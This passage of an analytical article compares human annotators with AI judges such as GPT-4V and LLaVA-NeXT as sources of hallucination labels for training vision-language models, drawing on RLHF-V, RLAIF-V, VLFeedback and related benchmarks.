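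Checking the disputed pairs against their images would show whether GPT-4V or a given annotator is more accurate. At 76% agreement, the two differ on about 48 of 200 pairs. They are both right or both wrong on the other 152, so those pairs don't affect which is more accurate. Li and colleagues print two disputed pairs, and every annotator disagreed with GPT-4V on both.

One question was whether there was an analogue clock with a white frame on the wall. The annotators confirmed that the clock was there. GPT-4V gave 1 out of 5 for visual faithfulness to an answer that placed the clock on the right, and 5 to the answer that there was no such clock.

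The other pair described cattle in a barn. A long, rambling answer mentioned tags on the cows' ears, while a short one said the picture showed a cow and a calf. The annotators considered the ear tags a hallucination and preferred the short answer. GPT-4V chose the long one and listed the ear tags among the details that made it helpful. It also scored helpfulness inconsistently across the two pairs. It gave the short answer a 1 because it detected no calf, but gave the "yes" answer a 5 although it detected no clock.

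Li and colleagues chose the winner of each pair by averaging the scores for helpfulness, visual faithfulness and ethics, so an extra point for helpfulness could make up for a lost point for faithfulness. LLaVA-RLHF's form didn't allow this trade-off.

GPT-4V was one of the twelve models whose responses it scored. It gave itself an average of 4.60 for visual faithfulness, a full point above the next best models. Li and colleagues warn that its scores may be biased towards its own habits and towards detailed answers in general. The averages also changed between the two papers. LLaVA-1.5-13B ranked second overall in 2023, with 3.98, and tenth in the later paper, with 3.06. The later dataset added only about 2,100 red-teaming prompts to the original 80,000, too few to cause such a drop. Some of the responses or scores must have changed, or one of the tables is wrong.

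### Errors of sight

GPT-4V's own responses show how it could go wrong as a judge. For RLHF-V, Yu and colleagues had people check these responses, and 45.9% contained a hallucination. Object errors appeared in 22.6% of responses, position errors in 12.3% and number errors in 11.0%.

Some of these errors came from associating objects with the scenes where they usually appear. Yu and colleagues took the ten most common objects in each of four kinds of scene and measured how often models hallucinated them. GPT-4V's rate for living-room objects was 8.2% across all images but 19.4% in images of living rooms. Its rate for bathroom objects rose from 5.9% to 13.3% in bathrooms, while its rates for kitchen and street objects barely changed in their own scenes. A judge with this weakness might well accept a response that mentions a nonexistent brass scale at a market stall, because stalls often have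 one.

However, writing a description is harder than checking one, because a writer has to get every detail right, while a judge comparing two responses only has to find the difference that matters. If each response makes ten claims and errors are independent, only about 6% of claims need to be wrong for 45.9% of responses to contain an error. GPT-4V also mentioned 2.1 times as many objects as the RLHF-V model, which gave it more chances to be wrong.

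There is also some direct evidence about GPT-4V as a judge. Jiang and colleagues asked GPT-4V and a detector they had trained to identify hallucinated content in image descriptions, and the detector's answers were closer to the human annotations. In *RLAIF-V*, a later project by much of the RLHF-V team, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) needed an automatic judge for a new benchmark and decided against GPT-4V. According to the supplement, GPT-4V kept misjudging which objects were present and how many there were, but the paper gives no error rate.

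### Judging from a written reference

They instead chose text-only GPT-4, which compares a response with a written reference and can't misread an image because it never receives one. Sun and colleagues had used it this way for MMHal-Bench and reported that it agreed with people in 94% of cases. Yu and colleagues found it unreliable on the same benchmark because the references left too much out, so they had people count the hallucinations.

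GPT-4's hallucination rates for four models appear in *RLAIF-V*, and people's rates for the same models appear in *RLHF-V*:

| Model | Responses with a hallucination, according to GPT-4 | According to people |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-RLHF | 62.5% | 65.6% |
| RLHF-V | 51.0% | 52.1% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 38.5% | 52.1% |
| GPT-4V | 28.1% | 31.3% |

The human and GPT-4 hallucination counts differ by one to three of the 96 questions for three models, and by 13 for Qwen-VL-Chat, an open model from 2023. Human annotators gave Qwen-VL-Chat the same hallucination rate as RLHF-V, while GPT-4 gave it a rate more than 12 points lower. The two papers may have used different responses from the same model, which could explain part of the gap. GPT-4's rate was lower than the human rate for all four models, so on balance it seems to have missed errors rather than objected to true details.

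A fuller reference helps GPT-4 judge responses. Yu, Zhang and colleagues wrote descriptions averaging 706 words for the 120 images in their benchmark. They then showed people 100 of GPT-4's verdicts from that benchmark and 100 from MMHal-Bench. People agreed with 96 of the verdicts based on the long descriptions and 85 of those from MMHal-Bench. Both figures are probably a little high, because people saw the verdict before giving their own opinion.

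References also work well when the answer is short. For *HALP*, GPT-4 compared responses with known answers and matched the consensus of three experts on 97% of 200 items. Two-thirds of the questions in that dataset have yes-or-no answers. The result shows that GPT-4 can tell whether two texts agree, but the comparison did not test whether a model can find an error by looking at a photograph.

### Copying GPT-4V's descriptions

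Yu and colleagues also trained the finished RLHF-V model to reproduce 1,200 long image descriptions they collected from GPT-4V.

| Responses with an error | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any error | 55.5% | 75.3% |
| Objects | 21.9% | 45.2% |
| Positions | 7.5% | 10.3% |
| Numbers | 14.4% | 20.6% |

This erased all the model's gains from human corrections, since Muffin, the model it started from, had a rate of 74.7%. The retrained model mentioned 1.8 times as many objects. If each mention had been as likely to be wrong as before, the extra mentions would have raised the object error rate to about 36%. The actual rate was 45.2%, so individual mentions also became more likely to be wrong.

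Yu and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4V being able to see more than their model can. GPT-4V received images at 7.6 times the resolution, so it could correctly describe small details that their model couldn't see. Their model learned to write about such details anyway, so it made them up.

The experiment tested copying GPT-4V's text, so it isn't evidence against GPT-4V's labels. A label can instead indicate which of a model's own two responses is better, and the model can already produce both. GPT-4V could therefore be a good judge even if its text is a poor source to imitate.

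### Training on each source of labels

A judge's labels can also be tested by their effect on a model. Amirloo, Fauconnier and colleagues (2024) point out in *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* that most projects changed the dataset, the base model and the training method together, so nobody can tell which produced the improvement. For all the results below, people checked responses to the same 146 prompts.

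| Project and starting model | Source of labels | Hallucination rate before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silkie, from Qwen-VL-Chat | GPT-4V | 61.0% | 54.1% |
| RLHF-V, from Muffin | People | 74.7% | 55.5% |
| RLAIF-V 7B, from LLaVA 1.5 | LLaVA-NeXT, an open model | 67.1% | 44.5% |
| RLAIF-V 12B, from OmniLMM | OmniLMM itself | 52.7% | 35.6% |

GPT-4V's labels look weakest here, but Silkie's training data covered many tasks besides avoiding hallucination, and about half of RLHF-V's improvement came from ordinary question-answering data.

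Li and colleagues made a closer comparison by training Qwen-VL-Chat with the same method on 1,400 human corrections from RLHF-V and, separately, on 1,400 pairs labelled by GPT-4V. The human corrections improved its score on MMHal-Bench, while GPT-4V's labels left it about the same. On MM-Vet, a test of general ability, GPT-4V's labels raised the score and the human corrections lowered it. Li and colleagues present these results as favouring AI labels because they covered more skills, but the human corrections were better for reducing hallucination.

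That comparison is still confounded. Each human pair consisted of a response and a lightly edited version of it, while each GPT-4V pair consisted of the best and worst of several models' responses. The prompts also differed. GPT-4V's labels were far cheaper than the same number of human labels, and training on all of them raised the MMHal-Bench score from 2.89 to 3.02 out of 6. On general tests, Li and colleagues saw almost no improvement until they used at least a fifth of the dataset, so a sample of 1,400 was probably too small to show how useful GPT-4V's labels are.

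Training on GPT-4V's labels also worked better than training on either of two crude rules. Always preferring the longest response lowered the model's score on a perception test from 1,439 to 1,334, and always preferring GPT-4V's own response lowered it to 1,210, while GPT-4V's labels raised it to 1,540. Part of the gap comes from format, because models trained with the second rule gave detailed answers where the test required short ones. Even so, GPT-4V's labels evidently reflected more than a preference for longer responses.

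Yu, Zhang and colleagues ran the most informative experiments, all on LLaVA 1.5 with 7 billion parameters. In their method, LLaVA 1.5 writes several responses to the same prompt. A language model splits each response into short claims and turns each claim into a question, such as "Is there a brass scale?" LLaVA-NeXT then uses the image to estimate the probabilities of "yes" and "no". Each response starts at 0 and loses one point for every claim where "no" is more likely. If LLaVA-NeXT answered every question correctly, the second market description would score −4 and the accurate one 0. Counting errors favours short responses, so the researchers dropped pairs with very short winners until winners and losers had nearly equal average lengths.

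The table shows the share of responses on Object HalBench that mention objects that aren't in the image, and accuracy on the yes-or-no questions in AMBER. The two groups of experiments used different data, so rows are comparable only within a group.

| Training data | Object HalBench | AMBER accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 73.5% |
| *Prompts from RLHF-V* | | |
| Human corrections of other models' responses | 28.5% | 76.4% |
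| LLaVA 1.5's responses, labelled by LLaVA-NeXT | 10.1% | 80.1% |
| The same, with human-corrected texts as winners | 25.7% | 73.3% |
| *Equal amounts of data* | | |
| VLFeedback, labelled by GPT-4V | 37.9% | 72.8% |
| LLaVA-NeXT, claim by claim | 20.6% | 80.5% |
| OmniLMM, claim by claim | 33.0% | 75.2% |
| LLaVA-NeXT, whole responses | 53.1% | 73.5% |

Human corrections nearly halved the rate of object errors, but LLaVA-NeXT's labels reduced it much further. This doesn't mean that LLaVA-NeXT judges images better than people do. People corrected responses from Muffin, the original LLaVA and three other models, but none from LLaVA 1.5, which makes different mistakes. Yu, Zhang and colleagues found that LLaVA 1.5's hallucination scores were negatively correlated with Muffin's across types of question.

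In the third row of the first group, which shows the effect of the writing separately from the judging, the researchers kept the rejected responses but replaced the winners with the human-corrected texts. They say this made the labels more accurate and the winning responses better, but the error rate rose from 10.1% to 25.7%. They suspect that the model learned superficial differences between its own style and that of the corrected texts. If so, most of the advantage of AI labels in this experiment came from labelling the model's own responses, which people could also have labelled.

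GPT-4V's result has the same weakness, because VLFeedback's responses came from twelve models. The cleanest comparison is between the two ways of using LLaVA-NeXT. Training on its scores for whole responses brought almost no improvement, but training on its checks of individual claims lowered the object error rate to 20.6%. How the judge was questioned mattered more than whether it had 34 billion or 12 billion parameters.

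Yu, Zhang and colleagues also had people check the labels. They accepted 92.3% of GPT-4V's pairs and 96.7% of LLaVA-NeXT's pairs when it judged claim by claim, but only 66.7% when it judged whole responses. These figures can't be compared with the 76% in the VLFeedback paper, because here a pair also counted as correct if the two responses were equally good. The sample may also have been small, since the two LLaVA-NeXT figures match 29 and 20 out of 30.

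Results from separate papers allow a rough comparison between GPT-4V's labels and LLaVA-RLHF's human labels. Ordinary training on the human labels made LLaVA-1.5 slightly worse on Object HalBench in Qiu and colleagues' tests, while training on GPT-4V's labels clearly improved it in Yu, Zhang and colleagues' experiment. The training settings and amounts of data may have differed, but these results give little support to quick human comparisons of whole responses.

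Adding RLHF-V's human corrections to the RLAIF-V data reduced object errors more than the AI labels alone did. Some of the improvement may not require a judge. Amirloo and colleagues used no human or GPT-4V labels. They created losing responses by restricting a model's access to the image while it wrote, and got results competitive with those from much larger datasets.

A search found no experiment in which researchers trained the same model once on human labels and once on GPT-4V labels for the same pairs of image responses. Such an experiment would be cheap to run, because LLaVA-RLHF's 10,000 comparisons are public and already have human labels, so only the GPT-4V labels are missing.

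### Newer judges

GPT-4V is obsolete, but newer models also often choose the wrong response. *VL-RewardBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2024) tested them on 1,250 pairs of responses, 749 of them about hallucination. GPT-4o chose the right response in 65.4% of pairs, or 62.4% when each of the three types of question counted equally. Gemini 1.5 Pro did about as well, and guessing would give 50%. Model judges were wrong on more than 67% of pairs that tested whether an object was present or what it was, compared with 41.8% of reasoning pairs.

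These scores are low partly because, for the hallucination and general questions, the researchers deliberately kept only pairs that four small models had all got wrong. Larger models tend to fail on the same pairs, so the scores are a poor measure of accuracy on ordinary ones. The reasoning pairs did not go through this filter, which also makes perception look worse than reasoning.

Judges have improved a lot since then. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues' 2026 reward model reached 83.5%. The people who checked the benchmark had an average kappa of 0.70 on a sample of 100 pairs, which is 85% agreement if the two options are equally likely. Some of the reward model's training data came from VLFeedback, which also supplied pairs to the benchmark, so a few may have overlapped. Yang and colleagues' model still got almost one in four hallucination questions wrong.

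Zhang, Zhao and colleagues' score of 79.3% on Multimodal RewardBench is less informative about hallucination. *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025) reports that the benchmark has 5,211 expert-labelled pairs. *BaseReward* (2025) lists six areas in it, including safety, knowledge and reasoning, and a judge can do well in several of them without seeing the image clearly.

Benchmarks also need responses from current models, whose errors are likely to be rarer and harder to spot. *You Only Judge Once* (2026) introduces a benchmark in which people ranked eight responses to each of 240 prompts. The models range from an early 7-billion-parameter LLaVA to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Almost any judge should prefer GPT-5 to the old LLaVA, so many of the 28 pairs in each ranking will be easy, and the useful ones here are those that compare two strong models.

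Recent AI judges still disagree with people quite often on the related task of deciding whether a generated image meets a request. In *Modality Maturity Index*, Patel, Hupkes and Strader (2026) had an AI judge check generated images, audio, video and other output against written criteria. The judge agreed with people on 70.8% of 1,499 judgements overall and on 66.5% of those about images. Some disagreements reflect different standards, because the people never saw the criteria, and the researchers attribute others to the judge's errors. These results may not carry over to hallucination labelling, where the judge decides whether a text describes an image correctly.

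### Sending only the hard pairs to people

If AI labels are mostly right, people could check only the doubtful ones, and *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to find them. A language model labels every pair of responses, and the researchers train a reward model on those labels. They then calculate how far the labelled winner outscores the loser. A large positive gap means the label fits the patterns in the rest of the data and is usually correct. A small or negative gap suggests a mistake. The labels with the most negative gaps are so likely to be wrong that the method reverses them automatically. People label pairs with the next-lowest gaps, and the researchers retrain the reward model on those answers plus the AI labels considered reliable. After several rounds, the labels were about as accurate as a fully human-labelled set, with 6% to 7% of the human work.

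Xu and colleagues tested this on two text datasets. With images, the method can miss consistent errors. If the AI judge never reads small price cards, its labels will be consistently wrong about them, and the reward model will learn the same mistake. Those pairs will have large positive gaps, so they are unlikely to be checked. Xu and colleagues do have people check a sample from the top of the list, but it is less than 0.1% of the data, or fewer than ten pairs in 10,000. That could reveal a judge whose preferences differ completely from people's, but not one that misreads small text. A project with images would need a larger random sample that includes both confident and doubtful labels.

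The method also depends on people accurately labelling the pairs that are hard for models. Suppose an AI judge mislabels 1,500 of 10,000 pairs, and a filter sends 2,000 pairs to people, including 1,000 of the mislabelled ones. If people label 90% of those 2,000 correctly, total errors fall from 1,500 to 700. If the pairs are so ambiguous that people can only guess, the total stays at 1,500 and the money spent on human labels is wasted.

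VL-RewardBench suggests that many hard pairs are ambiguous. Four small models all contradicted the existing label on 3,785 pairs. Human reviewers threw out 2,853 of these (75%) because the label was wrong, both responses were wrong, the responses differed only in style, or the image was too poor to judge. They spent about 65 seconds on each pair. Annotators who receive only hard cases should therefore be able to reject a pair, because forcing them to choose a winner would produce many noisy labels.

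People can also check a description of each image, then leave the repeated comparisons with responses to a model. For their benchmark, Yu, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4V draft long descriptions. Annotators earning about $10 an hour corrected errors and added missing details over at least three rounds, and at least two graduate students verified each description. Text-only GPT-4 can use these descriptions to judge any number of new responses to the same images. This method suits a fixed test set better than training data, because every new image needs its own description.

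### Choosing a source of labels

The case for human labels is strongest when the AI judge can't detect the errors that matter. This is likely with small print, crowded scenes and kinds of image that were rare in its training data. A pilot can test this. If careful annotators and the judge both label 500 image-text pairs and disagree on 120, researchers need to recheck only those 120 to compare their accuracy. If the annotators are right on 80 and the judge on 40, the annotators are 8 points more accurate overall, with a sampling error of about 4 points either way.

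Human labels are also the better choice when the set of corrections is small. A small set of human corrections helped Qwen-VL-Chat, while a set of GPT-4V labels of the same size did not. People are also better for labeling the pairs used to test an AI judge, because the judge can't be used to find the errors it consistently misses, and a second AI judge may miss the same ones.

AI labels are better suited than human labels to training in several rounds. As the model improves, its mistakes change, and labels on old responses become less useful. Yu, Zhang and colleagues collected new responses and labels for 4,000 prompts in each of four rounds, which took 48 hours in total on one machine with eight processors. Hiring and briefing annotators again for every round would take far longer. The AI judge should check one claim at a time, and it doesn't need to write better than the model it is training.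 For example, LLaVA-NeXT hallucinated in 53.4% of its own responses to the 146 prompts, while the model trained on its labels hallucinated in 44.5%.

Quick comparisons by crowdworkers, like those in LLaVA-RLHF, are hard to justify for new training data. They cost far more than AI labels, and a good share of them are probably wrong. A project that can afford human work will probably get more from paying fewer people to correct responses from the model it is training.
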